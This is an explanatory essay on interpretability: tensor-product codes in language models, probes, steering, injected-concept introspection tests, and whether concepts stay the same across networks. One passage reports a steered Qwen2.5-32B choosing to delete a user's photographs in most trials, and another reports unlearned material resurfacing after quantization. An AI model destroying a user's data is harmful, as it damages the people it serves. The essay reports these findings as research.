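These figures are meaningful because the equation evidently fits only when its roles suit what the network has learned to record. Roles defined by a letter's neighbours did worse than two-sided positions in every case, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 two-sided positions. When networks learned to put letters in alphabetical order, so that the original order did not matter, a single shared role worked reasonably well.

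### Sentences packed into a full stop

Language models are harder to test because they produce a separate vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues began with the vectors at the full stop, the first point where the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b.

A separate decoder for each model learned to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector. It was always right for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", even when the vector was replaced with an equation with roles for subject, verb and object. With more varied sentences, the decoder usually reconstructed more than half exactly. Here roles based on word order fitted the vectors much better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder's task was to work out the grammar. The full stop's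 vector seems to encode mainly which word is in each position.

The decoder often did better with the equation's vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder's accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's encoding is an imperfect version of a tensor product, and that the decoder had learned to rely on the structure behind the imperfections. They see this as support for Smolensky's view that neural networks closely approximate symbol systems.

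But a trained decoder may pick up information the language model never uses, so in their next experiments the researchers used the model itself to read the information.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

GPT-OSS did six tasks in four domains. In arithmetic, it evaluated expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3. In logic, it chose the conclusion that followed from two premises. In coding, it predicted the output of short programs. In the three language tasks, it rewrote sentences in the passive voice, in the present tense, or as questions.

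McCoy and colleagues took all tokens that could differ from one problem to the next and replaced their vectors at all 25 layers of GPT-OSS with vectors computed from an equation. In the best equation, each token's vector contains that token and every earlier one, with roles specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x". With these replacements, accuracy was within about 2.4 percentage points of the model's own in every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Equations in which each vector contains only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several items.

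The match includes the model's weaknesses, and GPT-OSS by itself got only 76 per cent of the logic problems right. The equation may also include distinctions that the network doesn't make. If a network recorded only positions from the left, an equation that used positions from both ends could still fit perfectly, with half of each role unused. A good fit therefore shows that some tensor product matches the network's code, but not that the researchers chose exactly the right roles.

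### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

Because the code is a sum, one can edit a single part of it. For example, McCoy and colleagues start with the code for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", subtract the equation's code for "clever" describing the subject, and add its code for "clever" describing the object. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

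Across 31 kinds of edit, an average of 90.3 per cent of attempts succeeded. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective worked 98.0 per cent of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8 per cent, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2 per cent. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

In GPT-OSS, editing a word's own vector was usually enough to swap that word for another. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the vectors of later tokens were edited too. The model therefore stores a word's identity fairly locally and spreads information about its role more widely.

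An edit to a word's role might only change its place in the word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits like these:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

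Both changes move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but they differ grammatically. If the edits affected only word order, each should also work on the other's sentence. Edits succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time on their own sentences. Swapped edits succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time in twelve of sixteen comparisons, but 38 to 61 per cent of the time in the other four, all of which involved relative clauses. GPT-OSS's code therefore reflects grammar and, to a lesser extent, word order.

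### Pairings the equation had not met

A network that memorised a separate vector for each pairing, such as cats-as-subject, could pass most of these tests. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this when they built a network with a random vector for each pairing of letter and position and found that DISCOVER fitted it well.

However, DISCOVER failed on that network when the test included pairings left out of DISCOVER's own training, such as the letter C in third place. Its training had included C in other places and other letters in third place, but when pairings are memorised, these examples don't help predict the missing vector. If *n* pairings are missing, the best strategy is to put the leftover items in the empty places at random, which is right once in *n*! attempts. If DISCOVER does better than that, it is evidence that the network builds its pairings from shared parts.

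Almost all the real networks passed. The only letter network that failed was the standard transformer that had learned to alternate letters from the two ends of a list. GPT-OSS passed in every task except arithmetic. On the examples used to tune the method, with two missing pairings and where guessing would score 50 per cent, accuracy was 94 per cent for logic, 100 per cent for code and all three language tasks, and 43 per cent for arithmetic. Perhaps GPT-OSS has learned "3 as the second number" separately from "3 as the first number", which is easier with a few digits than with thousands of nouns.

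### Whether transformers can hold more than a list

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can't represent sentences the way people do. Klein distinguishes formats by how much structure they have: a set is unordered, a list is ordered, and a tree or graph has more structure than any list. Cognitive science suggests that people need trees or something similar for language. Klein thinks the representations in transformers have at most the structure of a list.

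The argument relies on the fact that, in most language models, later words cannot affect the vectors of earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". Only the later words show that "fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, so the model's vector for "fish" is the same in both. The model therefore can't build a tree by going back and attaching new words to old ones. Klein suggests that it instead tracks the states of a simple machine that could have produced the text, which requires only an ordered sequence.

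Klein concedes that each later position could carry the whole structure built so far, but doubts that this happens, because every position would need to support arbitrarily complex structures and there is no obvious mechanism for it. Yet McCoy and colleagues found something similar in GPT-OSS, where the best equation put all the earlier words, with their roles, into each token's vector. The edits with "popular" also show that word order is not all that matters.

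The results for full stops fit Klein's view better, since a numbered list described those vectors best. The sentences in that experiment also never had one relative clause inside another, and a fixed set of roles can represent grammar of such limited depth without a true tree, which can keep branching. "At most a list" therefore seems too strong for GPT-OSS, but nobody has shown that it has trees of the kind Klein attributes to people.

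### Familiar words in unfamiliar places

Neural networks often fail to handle a known word in a new position, which they should be able to do if they build sentences from reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues describe networks from 2020 that learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject during training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes networks from 2018 that learned commands such as "jump around left". They correctly interpreted the new command "jump around right", but did very badly on commands longer or shorter than those in training.

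Those networks were small and trained on one task, whereas the training data of current language models contains most common words in most positions. But the evidence McCoy and colleagues cite for poor generalisation includes studies of large language models published as recently as 2025.

This doesn't contradict their results on missing pairings, because they hid those pairings from DISCOVER, not from the network. A network might have an orderly code only for combinations in its training data. They compare this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. In a well-known example, its vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place.

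### Whether the recovered parts do any work

Fodor and McLaughlin argued against Smolensky that a part has to be present to have effects. The vector for cats, (1, 2), appears nowhere in the grid for "cats chase dogs" and has to be calculated from it. The result depends on which roles are assumed. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same grid would have a blend of cats and dogs as its subject. Something about the network has to make one set of roles the right one, and the obvious candidate is how its later layers use the code.

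Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, used unbinding to read the board from Othello-GPT, with squares as roles and colours as fillers. The result is good evidence that the code has structure. But recovering a part does not show that concepts combine like the words of a sentence, because a network need not unbind its own code to process it correctly.

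Successful edits are better evidence, but they are also inconclusive. If the equation is accurate, replacing one pairing with another puts the network in roughly the state that the other sentence would have produced, so the network will respond as it would to that sentence, however its later layers use the state. In arithmetic, edits to numbers almost always worked even though DISCOVER could not predict missing pairings, so successful edits do not require shared parts.

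Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, found signs that the role a probe can recover may differ from the one a model uses. They gave three language models sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. A linear probe on the activations at the end of a sentence identified who had acted on whom with 97.5 to 98.9 per cent accuracy. They then pushed the activations along a direction fitted to make the model name a particular person as the one who acted. This shifted the answers in two of the models. But if the push had changed the model's representation of who was acting, its effect should have depended on the person's actual role in the sentence. On that measure, it did no more than a push towards naming someone the sentence didn't mention.

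The edits may have been too weak, since an edit meant to swap one person for another barely affected any of the three models. The probes also transferred poorly to new pairs of people, but this is not evidence against tensor products. In a tensor-product code, reversing who acts on whom changes the activations by the difference between the two people multiplied by the difference between the two roles, so the direction a probe must detect depends on who the people are.

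An experiment that combined the hedgehog test with the edits could settle whether a language model uses the parts. Researchers would train a model on text in which "hedgehog" is never a subject. They would estimate the vector for "hedgehog" from its other positions and the subject role from other nouns, use the equation to construct "hedgehog" as a subject, and insert the result into the model's activations. Training could not have taught the model a response to this pairing, so if it still formed correct passives, questions and inferences about the hedgehog, its later layers would have to be responding to a filler and a role that also occur in other pairings. If it failed, while the same procedure worked for nouns that had appeared as subjects in training, the equation would be only a convenient description of pairings that the model had learned one by one.

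## Does the network use the concepts that researchers can read from it?

A concept that researchers can easily read from a network's activations might have no effect on what the network does. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, because bones change in regular ways as children grow, but nothing in the child's body uses this information.

### What a probe can learn by itself

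A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of finding something the network had already computed. For example, a probe can find "red" in the local code for coloured shapes, even though Olah pointed out that nothing in that code groups the red items.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned labels that someone invented afterwards, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

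For the coloured shapes, a control task could be to pick out four random items. In the local code, a probe that only weights and adds activations can pick out any four items perfectly, so its selectivity is zero and its success with "red" shows nothing about the code. In the semi-local code, which has a neuron for each colour and each shape, the same probe can pick out only 332 of the 1,820 possible groups of four. The four red items are one of those 332, so success with "red" does reflect how this code is organised. A large neural network used as a probe could pick out every group in either code, so its selectivity would be zero in both.

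Even a selective probe shows only that information is easy to read. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could read with what a model could answer. They gave nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, a language model with public training checkpoints. Without changing the text, they added a vector to the model's activations at every token of one sentence. The model had to say which sentence they had added the vector to, and a linear probe had to identify it from the activations at the point where the model answers.

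After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1 per cent of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. The probe could therefore easily read the information long before the model could answer with it. On a network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels.

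A model that answers poorly may still be able to use the information. When Rubin and colleagues altered the finished model's activations at a slightly later layer, its accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent.

### Removing, adding and swapping

To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and check whether the output changes. The simplest way is to remove the part of the activations that lies along the direction. In the earlier example of a wet dog, removing the "dog" part from the activations (0.8, 1.9) leaves (−0.4, 0.3), which represents only "wet". If the network then stops predicting barking, it probably relied on the "dog" direction.

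Removing a concept's direction from a network's activations is a fairly weak test of whether the network uses the concept. The removal may damage the network generally, so researchers should compare it with removing a random direction. If the network's behavior doesn't change, the network may still use the concept, because the same information may be stored elsewhere.

Adding a direction, which researchers call steering, is more informative because it should produce a particular behaviour instead of just disrupting one. If researchers add the "dog" direction while the network processes a picture of a violin, the network should respond as if there were a dog. But they can add the direction far more strongly than the network ever would by itself, and the direction may do nothing except make the word "dog" more likely in the output.

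The best of the three tests is to swap states between inputs. For example, researchers run the model on "The princess lost her crown" and "The prince lost his crown", copy the state that supposedly carries gender from the second run into the first, and check whether the model now predicts "his" after "lost". The copied value isn't artificially large, because the model produced it, and researchers know in advance which word to expect.

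*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases a general account of computation on this idea. In causal abstraction, a network carries out a computation if its states match the computation's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The swap has to be narrow, because copying a whole layer from one run to the other would change "her" to "his" but also change everything else, so the result would not be evidence about gender in particular.

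### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder in 2024 to find millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this feature became active for the bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for pictures. It reached its highest values only for this bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

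Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and its responses in other conversations kept returning to the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

Later work has made steering look less dependable. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders did poorly.

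Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied why steering works for some concepts and not others. They used a common method, in which the steering direction is the average activation for examples with a property minus the average for examples without it. Across six models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, steering worked better when this difference was large compared with the variation within each group (correlation 0.76).

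Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in superposition, so that they knew the true direction of each feature. In these activations, the same measure of separation closely tracked how well the calculated direction matched the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.91. When steering fails, the model may therefore still have the concept, and researchers may have calculated the wrong direction for it. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that these are only correlations, and they didn't test whether better separation causes better steering.

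### Planting a concept and asking about it

If a concept is available to a model as well as to researchers, the model might be able to report when it is active. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey made a concept vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activations for a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it replied.

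A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made that claim before using the word. The last requirement matters because adding a vector for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write "ocean" whether or not it can report anything about its own state. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm.

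Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injection also didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At its best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent trials, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7 per cent. Neither reported one in a few dozen control trials. But even at their best layers for naming the concept, Qwen named it correctly in only 13.9 per cent of trials and Llama in 12.9 per cent.

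The wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They think correct names come from the injection itself, which pushes the model to talk about the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports this separation by tracing how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept and how it names it. Some features respond to an injection and suppress others that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. Before it was trained as a chatbot, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one, so it couldn't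 do the task.

Other researchers doubt that even the yes-or-no answers show access to an internal state. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injection made small models more likely to answer "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or was a control question. The correlation between the two increases was 0.999. They caution that this may not apply to much larger models such as Claude Opus 4.

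Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that described the model as obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both done well at detecting real injections, often classified these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't distinguish the altered prompts from injections. The models' earlier success may therefore depend on a general sensitivity to anything odd.

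Singh and colleagues also point out that accurate reports wouldn't settle whether a system represents its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large, and it would often be right without representing anything about those states.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where it says the injection was, and presents this as evidence for a functional kind of self-monitoring. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

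All these experiments tell us less than they first seem to about whether a network uses its concept of bread. A model that says "yes" after an injection of "bread" may be responding to an unusual state, and it may say "bread" because the injection makes the word likely. It could give either response without using information about bread.

### A state that affects choices but not reports

A concept can also affect what a model does without appearing in the model's reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to models' activations during neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. They could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing.

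The models almost never reported pain. Qwen2.5-32B never did in 2,880 trials with an injected direction. For the smaller models, Ferrara compared the answers with the same model's answers when it was given only its own earlier words, without the injection. In 106 of 108 conditions, the model never named the right emotion with the injection unless it also did so without it. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference to reports of pain.

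A linear probe could still distinguish pain from sadness at the point where the model answered, with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. The direction also affected choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain direction and in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness direction. With a little extra training, the smaller models learned to report the pain direction in every trial on new tasks.

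A model can fail to report a state even when researchers can read that state, it changes the model's behaviour, and the model could learn to report it. A failure to report a state is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

"Pain" may not be the right name for what the models failed to report. Ferrara also asked them to complete sentences ending in "I feel:". At roughly the strength that earlier researchers had used, nine out of ten completions with the pain direction included self-critical words such as "guilty" or "worthless". No completion mentioned physical pain at any strength. The direction may track something closer to blame or failure, in which case a model that didn't answer "pain" was not necessarily wrong. The probe wouldn't reveal this, because it can distinguish the two directions even if either is mislabeled.

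### Influence without representation

A state may affect behaviour without representing anything. For example, the current in the wire between a doorbell's button and its chime carries information about whether someone is at the door. If you cut the wire, the chime no longer rings. If you add current, the chime rings. If you connect the wire to the neighbour's button instead, the chime rings for the neighbour's visitors. The wire passes all three causal tests, but few people would say that the current represents a visitor.

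John Krakauer and William Ramsey make a similar objection about the brain. They think that "causal mediators" can often explain as much as representations, and that standards of evidence for representation like those in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) are too low. Sprevak and Fallon describe Krakauer and Ramsey's paper as a reply to researchers such as Pohl and Walker.

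Ramsey has long held this kind of view. He and two other philosophers made the 1990 argument about the network with 16 propositions. In a 2007 book, which Tonneau (2011) reviews in *Metaphor and Truth*, he argued that many of the states scientists call representations are more like receptors or causal mediators.

Krakauer and Ramsey would demand evidence about how the rest of the system uses a state in more complex operations. The doorbell's current does only one thing. A state for dogs would have a better claim to be a representation if the network used it to predict barking, judge whether the animal could fit in a suitcase, and work out why the postman ran away. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is weaker evidence of this kind of use than its fame suggests. Many kinds of input activate the feature, but the most striking result, that forcing the feature on makes the model talk about the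 bridge, could be a fairly simple effect on which words the model prefers.

Beckmann and Queloz think the evidence supports a more generous conclusion. They start from a view common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. By this standard, a feature that brings together names, descriptions and pictures of one bridge gives the model a basic form of understanding, which they call conceptual. In two further forms that build on it, a model can connect features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and can find a rule that replaces many separately memorised facts.

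They accept that a feature must do more than match something in the world, since any system that compresses its data efficiently will have internal variables that match whatever produced the data. They therefore also require that the feature help cause the model's behaviour and that this causal role explain the model's success at the task. This answers part of the objection, since it excludes matches that have no effect. But the current in the doorbell also helps cause the chime and explains why people answer the door. The doorbell lacks the variety of connections. If that variety makes the difference, researchers should measure it directly by testing how many unrelated tasks depend on the same feature.

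Beckmann and Queloz also say that a model can have this kind of understanding and still use crude shortcuts. It might answer one question about dogs using a general feature and another by repeating a common phrase. Evidence that a model uses a concept in one task therefore doesn't by itself show that it uses the concept in another.

### How to test for a mistake

It must be possible to apply a concept wrongly, and Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the steered Claude did so when it described itself as a bridge. The description was false, but Templeton and colleagues had forced the feature to be active, so it is hard to say that the model had mistaken anything for the bridge. Similarly, a fuel gauge hasn't measured the fuel badly if someone pushes its needle to "full".

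Some of Lindsey's trials come closer. With strong injections, models sometimes treated a concept as something present. After an injection of "dust", one model described a faint speck of dust. But at more moderate strengths, models could often name an injected word as a "thought" and still correctly copy the sentence they were given, so the injection didn't simply work like a false perception. In both cases, the researcher had again put the concept there.

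A proper test would need an error that the network makes by itself. Suppose a horse on a dark night activates a state that researchers call "dog". Before calling this an error, they would need evidence from training that the network has the state because it helped with dogs, and that training did not reward the same response to horses seen in the dark. Without that evidence, the disjunction problem would remain.

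They would then check the network's predictions. If it has misidentified the horse as a dog, it should predict barking and an animal smaller than its owner. If the state means "dog or horse on a dark night" and the network uses it that way, it should give both barking and neighing a substantial probability. Finally, the researchers would replace the state with the one that the same horse produces in daylight. All the wrong predictions should disappear together, while the network's other predictions should still fit a dark scene. A state that only influences the output could pass some of these tests, but there would be no reason to expect this pattern of connected errors from it.

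The experiments by Templeton, Lindsey and Ferrara don't meet these conditions, because the researchers created the unusual states themselves. It is unclear whether anyone has run a complete test of this kind.

Othello-GPT would be a good place to start testing whether a network uses its own encoding errors, because the true board is always known. Probes rarely get the board wrong when reading it from the network's activations, and some of these errors may come from the probe while others may come from the network's own encoding of the board. Researchers could check whether the network predicts moves that are legal on the board the probe reads but illegal on the real one. If correcting the encoding of a single square then removed those illegal moves, it would show that the network had encoded that square incorrectly and used the incorrect encoding in its predictions.

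## Is it the same concept after noise, damage or a change of network?

Two people who talk about dogs presumably share a concept, although their brains have different numbers of neurons and different connections between them. Anyone who locates concepts inside networks has to explain what makes two concepts the same when they are encoded so differently. The explanation should also settle whether a network keeps its concept of a dog after some of its units fail.

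### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

The philosopher Paul Churchland identified a concept by its position in a space of neural activity. The concept of a dog is near that of a wolf and far from that of a teapot, and on Churchland's view these relations give the concept its content. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two people's concepts can have the same position only if their spaces have the same dimensions. Two networks may have different numbers of units, and nothing guarantees that the seventh unit of one does the same job as the seventh unit of the other. Matching the dimensions would require knowing which ones have the same meaning, but sameness of meaning was what the theory had to explain.

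Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions don't have to match. If a concept's content depends on what it is near, it is enough to compare the distances between points. In this example, one network has two units and the other has three:

| | Activations in network 1 | Activations in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Wolf | (3, 3) | (0, 3, 3) |
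| Teapot | (12, 3) | (6, 6, 9) |
| Kettle | (12, 0) | (8, 4, 8) |

In network 1, the dog and the kettle differ in only one unit, while in network 2 they differ in all three. Yet in both networks the distance from the dog is 3 to the wolf, 9 to the kettle and about 9.5 to the teapot, and the other distances match too. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is the correlation between the two lists of distances, which here is 1. It would still be 1 if every activation in one network were doubled.

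Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four formats, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three formats were based on measurements of the light at different wavelengths, and the fourth gave each sample only a serial number. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same format but started from different random weights, and above 0.8 between networks that used different measurement formats.

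A second experiment used networks with three to ten hidden units. The average correlation was 0.934 among networks with the same input format, but about 0.3 between those that received measurements and those that received serial numbers. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the likely cause.

The evidence across "species" is weaker than it first appears, because the three measurement formats already resembled one another before any training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Serial numbers were the hardest test because they were almost unrelated to the measurements, and they matched least well.

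### What distances leave out

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore object that Churchland confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a semantic space is a property such as hardness or weight, while each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron. Even if two brains are in similar states, it takes a further argument to show that those states have similar contents.

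Fodor and Lepore's examples concern differences in belief. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Or suppose one person knows roughly how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences two people can have and still share a concept, and find no answer in the geometry.

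The example of the rocks is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell than to Churchland. Someone who thinks that rocks are alive would presumably place them closer to turtles, which would change the list of distances but hardly change the overall correlation. With 627 items there are 196,251 distances, and moving one item affects only 626 of them, or 0.3 per cent. We therefore can't infer from a high correlation between two networks that they share a given concept. To check that, we would have to compare the distances from that concept to the others separately.

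*Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Churchland's defenders cannot use these simulations to answer the problem about differing beliefs. One reason to agree is that all the networks learned the same five labels for the same colour samples, so none lacked information that the others had, as someone who has never heard of Guadalajara does.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity would be enough even if someone could measure it. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but a person who wants a diamond won't be happy with the imitation. We can explain what she does only if her desire and her beliefs are about the same thing, not merely similar things. The distinction between a concept and a conception helps here, because distances may measure how similar two people's conceptions of Nebraska are, while something else makes both conceptions of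 Nebraska.

Similar distances can also have different causes. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how comparing distances can mislead researchers about mechanisms. For example, if every dog in a set of test pictures is on grass and every teapot is on a table, a network that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds could have nearly the same distances.

Conversely, distances can differ between networks that do exactly the same thing. Suppose the second unit of network 1 became ten times as active, and the weights leading from it shrank to a tenth of their size. The network's outputs would stay the same, but the dog would be 30 from the wolf and only 9 from the kettle.

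Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found such differences in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then rebuild it. At each finite sample size, none of the 48 pairs of runs with plain training had closely matching distances or nearest neighbours. When they added a penalty on large weights, a common practice, the runs matched reliably with 4,096 or more examples. The penalty made the networks reach one particular solution out of many equivalent ones. Similar distances may therefore depend on how the networks were trained as well as on what they do.

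### Removing units and rounding weights

Within a single network, distributed codes tolerate scattered damage well. If the direction for "dog" is spread evenly over 4,000 units and a random tenth of them fail, a later unit that reads this direction still receives about 90 per cent of the signal. If other concepts are spread just as evenly, the distances between concepts all shrink by about 5 per cent, so they still correlate almost perfectly with the original distances.

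Large language models can lose much more than this if the weights to remove are chosen carefully. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh set at least half the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters to zero, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Their method also adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

Some parts of a network matter far more than others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that deleting a single weight can leave a model unable to write sensible text. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found a similar weakness in activations in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. In the models that study used to generate text, the first token had an unusually large activation that depended little on the content, and replacing it ruined the rest of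 the output. The damage affected something that the whole system needs in order to run. It does not show that these models kept their concept of a dog in one number, just as fainting does not show that a person has lost the concept.

Rounding affects every weight slightly. A 16-bit weight can have 65,536 different values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) tested rounded versions of Llama 3.1 in more than half a million evaluations. One 8-bit format caused no loss of accuracy, another reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent, and rounding only the weights to 4 bits worked about as well as 8-bit formats. These figures measure test performance, so they are only indirect evidence that individual concepts survived.

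Rounding a model's weights can even restore knowledge that seemed to be gone. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained to forget certain material. When the training was designed to protect their other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the material before rounding and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. The training had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. For example, if training moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3. A model that no longer shows any sign of a concept may therefore still have nearly everything it needs to use it.

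Noise tends to blur fine distinctions long before it affects coarse ones. Suppose each unit's activation in network 1 varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The activations for a dog will be closer to the wolf's usual point than to the dog's about 7 per cent of the time, and closer to the kettle's about three times in a million.

Brain damage can have a similar effect. In semantic dementia, a disease of the temporal lobes, a patient may start calling a zebra a horse, and later call it only an animal. Rogers and colleagues reproduced this order of loss in 2004 by removing connections from a distributed network. It is hard to say whether the patient who says "horse" has lost the concept of a zebra or still has the concept but a poorer conception of it. Both descriptions fit the same loss of detail, so measuring distances more accurately would not show which is right.

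### Cells that change while behaviour stays the same

Brains also change their codes without any damage. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) recorded the same neurons over several weeks in mice that had learned to navigate a virtual maze (*Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*). Many cells stopped responding to their original part of the task and others took over, while the mice continued to do the task well. Neuroscientists call such changes representational drift.

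Drift can be extensive. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Schoonover, Fink and colleagues trained a classifier to identify smells from the activity of neurons in mice. It worked on activity recorded the same day, but on activity recorded about a month later it did little better than guessing.

Drift would destroy a concept that had to keep the same cells, but a concept that depends only on the relations between patterns could survive, because the whole arrangement might rotate without changing its shape. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, found something close to this in the parts of monkeys' brains that control movement, where the overall pattern of activity was stable for up to two years once they had aligned recordings from different days. Some of the apparent change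 came from electrodes picking up different neurons, so the result doesn't show that every drifting code keeps its shape.

Whatever reads a drifting code must change to match it, as with the engineer's scrambled layer. An artificial network's codes do not drift in this way if its weights stay fixed after training, but further training can change them.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Independently trained networks are a larger test of whether concepts can be the same under different codes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggested that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that ideal forms lie behind the imperfect things we perceive.

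Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations in a vision model were closest to its own. They did the same for the captions in a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

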